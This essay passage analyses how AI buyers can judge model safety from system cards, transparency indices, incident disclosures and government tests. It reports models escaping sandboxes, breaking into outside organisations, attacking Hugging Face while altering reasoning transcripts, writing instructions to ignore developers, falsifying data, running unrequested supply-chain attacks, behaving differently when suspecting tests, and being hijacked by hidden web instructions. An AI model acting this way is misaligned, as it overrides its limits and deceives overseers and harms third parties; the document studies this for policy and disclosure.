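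Developers also keep learning after the sale. An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can notice a new kind of failure before most of its customers do. Daughety and Reinganum's idealised market rules this out. They find that when a firm without liability does learn of a failure first, it has no incentive to warn its customers, even if a warning would let them avoid the harm by no longer using the product. Strict liability or a legal duty to warn would give the firm that incentive when the harm is large enough.

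Even developers that don't know the expected harm of their systems know how much care they took. The result that hidden care goes unrewarded requires only that buyers can't see how much care a developer took. A developer that skipped a month of testing may not know how much expected harm this added, but unlike its customers, it knows that it skipped the testing.

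## What developers publish, what they keep back and how late they tell

A developer can use the system card it publishes with a new model to tell customers how careful it has been. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, shows how far such a report can help a buyer estimate a model's expected harm.

### Reading a system card as a buyer

Anthropic sorts its models by what they could help someone do, and treats Opus 5.5 as having passed CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new ones. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low". On cyberattacks, Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every test in the card, and Anthropic had found no critical way around its safeguards.

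The cyber results are relevant to two of the five estimates in the previous section's hacking example: how much the system adds to an attack's chance of success, and how often attempts get past the safeguards. But a buyer can't use "at least as well as Mythos 5.1" to calculate how many more attacks would succeed, or use the absence of a critical flaw to calculate what share of attempts would fail. The buyer would also have to guess the other three estimates.

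Many of the other results compare Opus 5.5 with earlier models. In longer conversations, it behaved better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards that customers get, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. To decide whether it is safer overall, a buyer would have to weigh the improvement on biological weapons against the decline on surveillance, which requires some idea of how likely and how bad each harm is.

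Buyers get more exact information about cost than about safety. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic states that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. On safety, it states that outside evaluators tested the model before release, that the model has the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, and that it is "much less likely" than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

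### What "low" could mean

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the argument for the "low" rating. One of its numbered claims is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", so Anthropic does use the concept that Askell and colleagues had in mind. In other claims, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that there is severe and pervasive misalignment it has failed to detect, and thinks that if there were, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

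Readers may put very different numbers on these phrases. Suppose one reader takes them to mean a 1% chance of such misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards hold, which gives a 0.4% chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards fail. Another reader, who takes them to mean 0.1% and 80%, gets 0.02%. If every such failure led to a $1 trillion catastrophe and the model had 10 million users, the expected harm would be $400 per user for the first reader and $20 for the second. Both figures are too high, because a misaligned model with weak safeguards might still do no damage, but the twentyfold difference comes entirely from how the two readers interpret the words.

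Anthropic also lists ways its argument could fail. Models might conceal their abilities better than the company believes, and they might recognise tests more often.

### A failure rate from an artificial test

Anthropic publishes some failure rates. It tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

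A buyer can use the 3.3% only if it knows how often its own work would put the model in a similar position. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year and an escape would cost it $50,000. If one task in 100 resembles the test, the company should expect 3.3 escapes a year, at a cost of $165,000. If only one task in 10,000 does, it should expect one escape in about 30 years, at an average cost of $1,650 a year.

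The comparison between models is more useful. If Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 faced the same situations, choosing Opus 5.5 would cut the expected harm from escapes by more than 90%, however much harm an escape does. But this holds only if the models behave in use as they do in tests. Mythos 5.2, released in November, escaped in only 3.1% of scenarios, but it and the related Fable 5.2 more often suspected that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

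As a worst case, suppose that Mythos 5.2 never escapes when it suspects a test. If it was suspicious in half of the scenarios, it escaped in 6.2% of those where it was not. If it was suspicious in 90% of the scenarios, it escaped in 31% of the rest, not far below the 39% for Mythos 5.

### Who decides whether a model has passed a threshold

The threshold categories also depend on Anthropic's judgement. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the assessments in the November system card "a function of vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a line. He wants to know in advance which results would count as crossing it. He still agrees that the model has not reached CB-2, and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low.

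His main objection concerns a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic concluded in the card that using the model internally did not double its pace of progress. But thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times the normal pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so a doubling remained possible. He says Anthropic updated its S-1 the day after the release to tell investors it had met the threshold.

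The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic told investors that it based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it observed in current ones. But a customer who read only the system card would not have known that Anthropic considered the threshold met.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Each developer decides what to put in its system cards, which makes it hard to use them to compare companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on the same 100 indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on what they disclose, and collected the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic.

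The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, while IBM's score of 95 was the highest in the index's three editions.

The fall in the average score may overstate how much more secretive companies became. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and made several stricter. They also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, so they may account for nearly half of the fall. The comparison is rough because the 2024 average included five companies not in the 2025 edition.

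Some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The risk indicators cover whether a developer lists the risks it considered, tests for them before release, names its outside evaluators and publishes enough for others to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that developers usually run many tests on their flagship models but explain little about their methods. Outsiders often can't repeat the tests, and only some companies let third parties test a model before release. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a buyer can't tell whether a model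 has learned to do a task or was trained on the answers.

Companies were especially secretive about what happens after release, including how much people use the models, what they use them for and what effect this has. A buyer would need this data to estimate misuse and exposure in the hacking example. None of the 100 indicators requires an estimate of expected harm, so a company could get full marks without giving its customers one.

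The index shows little sign that disclosure is unraveling among the largest companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may mean that business customers ask for more information. But none of the three makes the most capable models, so a buyer who needs a frontier system can't switch to one of them.

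### When the public learned of the 2026 incidents

The index appeared in December 2025. In 2026, AI models repeatedly took unauthorised actions outside their tests or training. The dates in the table show how long the news took to reach the public, and "by" marks the latest date the developer could have found out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
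|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models uploaded files to public websites | October 2025 and January 2026 | By 16 September 2026 | 16 September |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | Late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agents wrote thousands of posts on a German wiki | Before September | By 5 September | 4 September |
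| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent evaded internet restrictions during training | 20 September | By 25 September | 25 September |

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported an attack on 16 July, before anybody had identified the agents responsible as OpenAI's, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that they probably were. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) dates OpenAI's first public admission to the following day. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

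OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. Anthropic found three breaches, the earliest from April, and tried to contact all three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two Anthropic reached had not noticed the breaches.

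Both developers told the public soon after they found out, OpenAI within about a day and Anthropic within nine days of OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's earliest breach became public at least three months after it happened, and most of that delay came before Anthropic discovered it. The evidence was in Anthropic's records, but nobody recognised it until the company reviewed its own test runs. A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident would not have shortened that part of the delay.

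By contrast, the public learned of the wiki incident from outside researchers, although OpenAI apparently knew about it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

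The first account of an incident may also be incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted to one victim, Hugging Face. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* relays a Reuters report that the company's review later found more cases of agents getting out of their test environments. By early August, according to Digital Trends, OpenAI had disclosed break-ins at four other organisations, which a buyer assessing the company on 22 July would not have known about. In September, Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that new evidence pointed to a wider campaign by the agents than the company had disclosed.

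The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that the probes of US government websites took place over the summer. They became public on 25 September, and OpenAI said it did not consider them breaches. The incident during training happened on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), and became public within five days.

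### OpenAI's six reports and its new deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models and a procedure for disclosing future cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet and exchanged messages between training runs that should have been separate. The earliest case dated from the previous October, more than ten months before the public heard of it.

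Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI then puts it on one of three tracks:

- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within 6 business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI publishes it within 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, publication takes longer.

Six business days is about 8 calendar days, and 12 is about 16. An incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Employees whose managers decide against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership.

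The longest track is generally for complex cases involving third parties. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably be put on that track, so the fixed deadlines are least likely to apply to the incidents that outsiders most need to know about. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, so customers could learn that something had happened even if the details came much later.

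The procedure is voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that he would prefer stronger laws. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company had acted because the industry has no common disclosure standards, and that he hoped its approach would inform future rules.

OpenAI also cautioned that the six reports describe individual cases and don't show how often its models behave this way. The true number may be much larger. According to Mother Jones, Axios later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had got past monitors and safeguards. Most of the results were not public, and there was no known tangible harm.

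The tens of thousands of incidents cover two companies, and Mother Jones describes them as behaviour that the companies encourage in order to test safety. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI hid tens of thousands of accidents when it published six. Many of the incidents may be minor, or what the testers were trying to provoke, but customers can't check this while most of the results remain private.

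### Why a count is not a rate

To estimate expected harm, a buyer needs to know how often something goes wrong, which requires both the number of incidents and the number of times one could have happened. If the companies were investigating 30,000 cases, that would be one in 1,000 out of 30 million runs, but one in 100,000 out of 3 billion.

The same problem occurs within a single report. OpenAI found 27 occasions on which an unreleased model had added instructions to its own working summaries, including ones to ignore messages from the developer. That count would be alarming among 100 summaries but might be only a curiosity among 100 million.

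Two of the year's disclosures did include a total.

| Who counted | What they counted | Out of how many | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 break-ins at outside organisations | More than 141,000 test runs | Less than 1 in 47,000 runs |
| UK AI Security Institute | 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet | 122 test runs | About 16 actions per 100 runs |

Anthropic's figures come from Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The figures of the institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, come from Digital Trends. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

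The institute's rate is more than 7,000 times Anthropic's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of how models behave. One run can include several unauthorised actions, and these need not be break-ins. The runs may also have given the models different opportunities to cause incidents. If a model had a realistic chance of reaching an outside system in only 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,000 runs, the rate among those runs would be 3 in 1,000. A useful rate therefore requires an agreed definition of an incident and a total that includes only runs with similar opportunities for one.

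Even a well-defined rate from tests may not apply to the product that customers buy. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on public versions. A customer with those safeguards might see fewer incidents. But Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the tests developers publish before a release may not represent how the models have been used. If so, the published results could make a model look safer than it is.

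The number of incidents a developer reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents and finds 90% of them, while another has 100 and finds 20%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 36 and the second 20. A buyer who chose the developer with fewer reports would pick the one with more incidents and penalise the other for searching more thoroughly.

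### How much more developers know

Developers can examine every test they run, including those they never publish, and count both the failures and the tests. The public has six reports from OpenAI and a few disclosures like Anthropic's. Developers can therefore learn much more than the public about how often models misbehave in testing, and a developer could reduce this gap considerably by publishing both counts.

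But a developer that has the records may not know what is in them. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing during the Hugging Face attack, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter transcripts of their reasoning. Fortune reports that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. If that decline continues, developers will have more records but find them harder to interpret.

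Developers also know much less about damage outside their own systems. Anthropic could tell from its records that its models had entered three organisations' systems, but it would need information from those organisations to estimate the cost of the damage, and it could reach only two of them. Developers' information advantage over the public is therefore much clearer for incident counts than for expected harm.

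### Why developers withhold information

OpenAI's procedure allows it to delay details for security, legal obligations or responsible disclosure (giving those affected time to fix a weakness before others learn about it). An account of how an agent broke into a system could help other attackers, which is a good reason to withhold the method until the weakness is fixed, but a much weaker reason to withhold the date of an incident or the number of similar ones.

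Companies also have a legal motive to withhold information, because published reports, whether routine or about incidents, may help somebody sue them. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, and training data is one of the subjects on which companies disclose least. A company that lists its data sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. Strict liability could therefore encourage developers to take more care but make them more reluctant to publish what went wrong.

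Trade secrets are a plausible reason for withholding technical information, because competitors could learn from details of a model's training or from figures on how customers use it. Companies also have a reason to withhold test questions, because later models may train on published ones and the tests then stop working. Letting outside evaluators repeat the tests in private would avoid this. To protect trade secrets, a company could publish incident rates for broad groups of customers without naming any customer.

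Some inquiries are unfinished, as OpenAI's was when it had named only one victim. But customers keep using the product while the company waits for a complete account. A short notice that the company later corrects would be more useful to them, if they treat its figures as provisional.

Companies also disagree with outsiders about what they should report. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed an EU code with deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but says that thousands of posts on a dormant wiki don't fit neatly into the code's categories. Reports under the code go to regulators, not the public.

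A developer may also withhold bad news because it can lower the price customers are willing to pay, though the developer is unlikely to give that reason. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting a victim or its own sales. But a company can protect victims without withholding everything. In its July disclosure, Anthropic kept the names of the three organisations private but published the number of break-ins and the number of runs it had reviewed.

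## What individuals, companies and public bodies can find out for themselves

Most buyers know little beyond what developers choose to publish, but better-informed buyers may protect them. If enough customers can recognise a careless developer and refuse to buy from it, the developer may make its product safer to keep their business, and everyone else gets the safer product too.

### How a few informed buyers could protect the rest

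Salop and Stiglitz (1977) worked out this informed-minority argument for prices. In their model, some shoppers find out what every shop charges and the others pick a shop at random. If enough shoppers are informed, a shop that overcharges loses too many of them, so every shop charges the low price. If too few are informed, some shops survive by overcharging the rest. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) concluded that lawmakers should ask whether enough buyers compare offers to discipline sellers, rather than whether each buyer is well informed.

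The same reasoning works for safety. Suppose the developer in the licence example sells one version at one price, and that some buyers can see how much care it took while the rest trust it to take medium care. At a price of $26, a developer that takes medium care sells to everybody and earns $13 per buyer. If it takes no care, it earns $16 per sale but loses the informed buyers. With 10% of buyers informed, the careless developer earns an average of $14.40 per potential buyer, more than it would with medium care. With 25% informed, it earns only $12. (Cutting the price to $18 would keep everybody but earn only $8 per buyer.) Medium care becomes more profitable once more than 18.75% of buyers are informed, so informed buyers could secure medium care for everybody even if they made up less than a fifth of the market.

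Informed buyers' checks can protect uninformed buyers only if both groups get the same product and the informed buyers check for the hazards that the uninformed ones face.

### What individuals can learn

People who use a chatbot every day learn about its frequent and obvious faults, such as refusing harmless requests or forgetting instructions. They learn from the press about dramatic accidents that somebody has traced to a product. App ratings combine many people's experience, but rare harms barely change the average. Suppose a million people rate an app that seriously harms one user in 100,000. If the ten raters who were harmed all give it one star instead of five, its average rating falls by 0.00004 stars.

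Users may mistake a chatbot's sycophancy for good judgement because it tells them what they want to hear. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. Two people can therefore get different amounts of flattery from the same model without either noticing.

Other dangers show no sign until somebody exploits them. The institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on its user's behalf, for weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could let an attacker take over the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't use the flaws, but when it combined them with a way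 of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An ordinary customer would have been very unlikely to find this attack.

Parents face a similar problem when they choose a chatbot for a child. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. But the comparison covers only those two models, so it doesn't help a parent choose between OpenAI and a competitor. OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult cases and warns against treating the scores as estimates of how often problems occur in typical use.

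### What companies can check before they buy

Companies can send a supplier a security questionnaire that asks, for instance, where it stores data, who can read it and how soon the supplier would report a breach. The supplier can answer these questions from its own records, but if asked for the annual chance of a catastrophe, it would probably have no figure.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that purchasing standards, insurance, audits and checks by investors could all push developers towards safety. It also reports that large business customers are unsure how to measure and reduce the risks of bringing AI into their organisations, and that this uncertainty is a major barrier to adoption. A company that puts off buying any AI system because of this uncertainty gives developers no reason to improve, since careful and careless developers lose the sale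 alike.

Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (how widely the return could vary) and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a company with a λ of one half expects to gain $1 million from either of two systems, with a standard deviation of $400,000. Each system is worth $800,000 to the company. If one developer could show that its system's standard deviation was only $200,000, the company would value that system at $900,000, so the evidence would be worth up to $100,000 to the developer in this sale.

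The formula also gives rare disasters a lot of weight. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $1,000 but a standard deviation of $1 million. If this were the only uncertainty, the same company would deduct $500,000 on top of the expected cost. A cautious company could therefore reward a developer generously for preventing disasters, but only if it could find out which developer had done so.

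Pilot tests are better at measuring everyday accuracy than the risk of rare disasters. If a company tries a system on 2,000 of its own tasks and finds mistakes in 40, it can estimate the error rate at about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. If the system also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on each task, the company has only a 0.2% chance of seeing one during the pilot.

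A pilot can be too small to reliably measure even moderately rare misbehaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, using another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. Its monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. There were 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. At those rates, a company that tried each model on 2,000 tasks would expect about 1.3 flags for Astra and 2.7 for Sol. If the flags occurred independently, there would be about a one-in-three chance that Astra had at least as many as Sol. The company would also need a monitor like OpenAI's to notice the actions.

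Companies therefore have good reason to concentrate on data security and accuracy, because they can get answers about both and bear the losses when either fails. A test for catastrophic harm would cost far more and would mostly protect other people.

### What a contract can add

A company that can't measure a risk may still get the supplier to bear it. A warranty promises that the product will meet a stated standard, and an indemnity promises to cover the buyer's losses from certain claims. But a liability cap limits what the supplier has to pay. If a company pays $200,000 a year for a coding agent and the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the company will bear $4.8 million of a $5 million loss, even if the agent clearly caused it.

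Tomei and colleagues report that AI suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. This suggests that worried customers can change a supplier's terms even if they can't judge its product. But an unlimited indemnity has no cap on the amount paid, and it still covers only the kinds of claim it lists. If it covered only copyright claims, the supplier would have no extra reason to stop its agent from deleting databases.

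Buyers can also learn how safe a product is from broader promises. In the licence example, a promise to compensate buyers for all harm would cost the developer $12 a licence with no care and $4 with medium care, so a careful developer can afford to make the promise at a lower price. Other customers learn nothing from the promise, though, if the developer negotiates it privately.

### What government institutes see and publish

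Government institutes can learn much more than most buyers. OpenAI gives both AISI and CAISI access under voluntary agreements. In its tests of Astra, AISI could read the model's written reasoning before the public release and examine its behaviour without the usual safeguards.

AISI publishes some of its findings, and its 2026 reports cover cyberattacks, sycophancy, cheating in tests and attempts to escape from closed environments. Some compare developers. A joint assessment with CAISI found that Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, was behind the leading closed US models in cyber ability. The result helps people judge how useful Kimi K3 might be to an attacker, but a company that wants to use it for bookkeeping learns little about its own risk.

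On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had no safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody responding to attacks. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that the centre said assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. The advice is useful to any organisation that could be attacked, including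 those that don't buy AI.

TRT Haber also reports that the prime minister received the findings before publication, by which time GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks. It is unclear whether the departments that buy software also received them early. UK departments share some experience with AI. The government has tried using frontier models to find security weaknesses in departments' public code, and plans a second phase with more departments and models. These trials show what a model can do for a department, but a purchasing officer also needs to know what harm it might do.

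The US has a more direct link between testing and buying. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of federal agencies and runs USAi, a platform where they can try AI models before deciding what to buy. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announces an agreement for CAISI to support this testing. MeriTalk reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and test models itself. An official could then ask the specialists what a score means, which is better than reading a system card alone. But helping agencies test models does not mean telling them what developers told CAISI in confidence.

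### One model, several rankings

Buyers need comparisons of several models on the same test, such as AISI's September finding on GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave each model difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It then checked whether the model, without being asked, carried out a supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did.

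Sol ranks as more dangerous than Astra on other tests, but a buyer who saw only these figures would conclude the opposite.

| Who ran the test | What the test counted | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unrequested supply-chain attacks in a simulation | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target when a task is hard or impossible | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI | Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.063% | 0.135% |
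| Apollo Research | Falsified data in a simulated research task | 0.17% | 36% |
| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions that hijacked the agent within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27% |

OpenAI reported the fall from 48% to 0% in its launch announcement, where it called Astra its most aligned model. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the announcement left out AISI's supply-chain finding. OpenAI included an early version of the finding in the system card it published the same day, with attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). But the card gave no result for Sol on that test, so buyers could not compare the models until AISI published its own account 25 days later.

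These results are compatible because each test gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. A buyer should give the most weight to the test closest to its own use. For a company that wants an agent to do security research with internet access, that is AISI's test. The company could also act on AISI's finding that attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits.

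The 29.2% figure is a poor estimate of how often customers would see such an attack. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this behaviour, and had chosen conditions likely to provoke it. Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified one, the finding would be much weaker evidence about real use. Astra's good results are uncertain for the same reason. Apollo found mentions of being tested in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on the setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

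### Whether everyone gets the same product

Even buyers who can interpret all this protect other buyers only if both groups buy the same product. Suppose the developer in the licence example can tell which buyers are informed. It can sell them the medium-care version and sell uninformed buyers the careless one, both for $26. It then earns $13 from each informed buyer and $16 from each uninformed buyer, so the uninformed buyers get no protection however many informed buyers there are.

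Frontier developers do sell different versions to different customers, though not necessarily in this way. According to Gooding, the version of Astra that OpenAI released at launch helps review and repair code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI planned to relax some of these limits for security specialists through a programme called Daybreak. The most expert customers would then have a less restricted version, and they would learn little from using it about how well the public version's restrictions work.

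Different customers' versions of an OpenAI agent have the same underlying model. If a bank's security team finds that hidden instructions on a web page can hijack the agent, and OpenAI retrains the model to resist them, every customer benefits. Filters, monitoring and data storage can differ between customers, so a bank that demands better monitoring may be the only customer to get it.

Special contract terms can protect other customers too, if they give the developer a reason to improve the shared model. Suppose the developer fully compensates some buyers of the licence for any harm, while the rest have no claim and can't see how much care the developer takes. Moving from no care to medium care costs the developer $3 on every licence and saves it $8 in compensation on each licence with the special terms. Medium care therefore pays for itself once 37.5% of buyers have those terms, and the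 other buyers get it as well. If the compensation covered only half of the harm, 75% of buyers would need the terms.

Informed buyers protect others only from the hazards they themselves care about. A company that checks a chatbot's accuracy helps individuals who want accurate answers, but it has little reason to test whether the chatbot makes teenagers emotionally dependent, and even less to pay for tests of harm to strangers. AISI examines dangers to the wider public, but it can't put pressure on a developer by switching to a competitor. Its findings affect the market only if buyers hear about them and act on them.

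### Why nobody pays for a test that everyone needs

Buyers could in principle commission the tests they lack. Suppose a $2 million study would show which of two models was safer for a common kind of office work, and would save each of 1,000 companies $10,000 in expected harm. The companies would save $10 million in total, five times the cost of the study, but a company that paid for it alone would spend $2 million to save $10,000.

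If all 1,000 companies shared the cost equally, each would pay $2,000 and come out $8,000 ahead. A company that refused to contribute would come out the full $10,000 ahead, because it could read the published results for free. Keeping the results secret from companies that didn't pay would help to collect the money, but it would leave those companies uninformed and might not work for long.

A buyer large enough to make 200 of the 1,000 purchases would pay for the whole study without other buyers. Governments sometimes buy on that scale, and USAi already lets agencies share the cost of testing, so the agencies that use it don't have to build their own testing environments. Bordoloi (2026) reports that more than 25 federal agencies were using the platform by June, and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

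Zero Energy shows why it would be wasteful for every buyer to build its own test instead of sharing one. AISI had to build the network, with help from a security company and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre. Once it existed, the median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which almost any company could afford.

According to TRT Haber, AISI's specialists had planned to use the network as a test for several months, but the models beat it the first time they tried. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rates can no longer be used to tell which is more capable, although GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast. Anyone who funds such tests therefore has to keep paying for harder ones.

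## Whether buyers change what they buy when they learn of a danger

The news in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face did not seem to drive OpenAI's customers away. Press reports put the company's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at over $40 billion on 13 August and nearly $70 billion on 29 September.

Those figures turned out to be unreliable. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion. The earlier, higher figure came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI does not. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that the August estimate came from the same kind of adjustment,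 so the rise from $40 billion to $50 billion doesn't measure OpenAI's growth either.

Quarterly sales are easier to compare. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) puts OpenAI's sales at $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion for the first three quarters of 2026, so they grew by 49% in the third quarter, when the attack happened. Anthropic's sales grew by 48% in the same quarter, from $11.5 billion to $17 billion, although on 30 July it disclosed break-ins by its own models.

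Buyers may still have reacted to the attack. Demand for AI was growing quickly, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents. Nobody can measure the attack's effect directly, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have sold without it. If sales would otherwise have grown by 60%, they would have reached $10.7 billion, and the attack would have cost OpenAI about $700 million in sales even as its revenue grew by nearly 50%. Anthropic's sales can't serve as the comparison because its customers had also received bad news.

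Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that sales then stalled, with annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The story's inside sources mostly blame the lacklustre debut of a new model, GPT-6.2, though the stall could also be read as a delayed reaction by buyers to danger.

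### What business customers paid for

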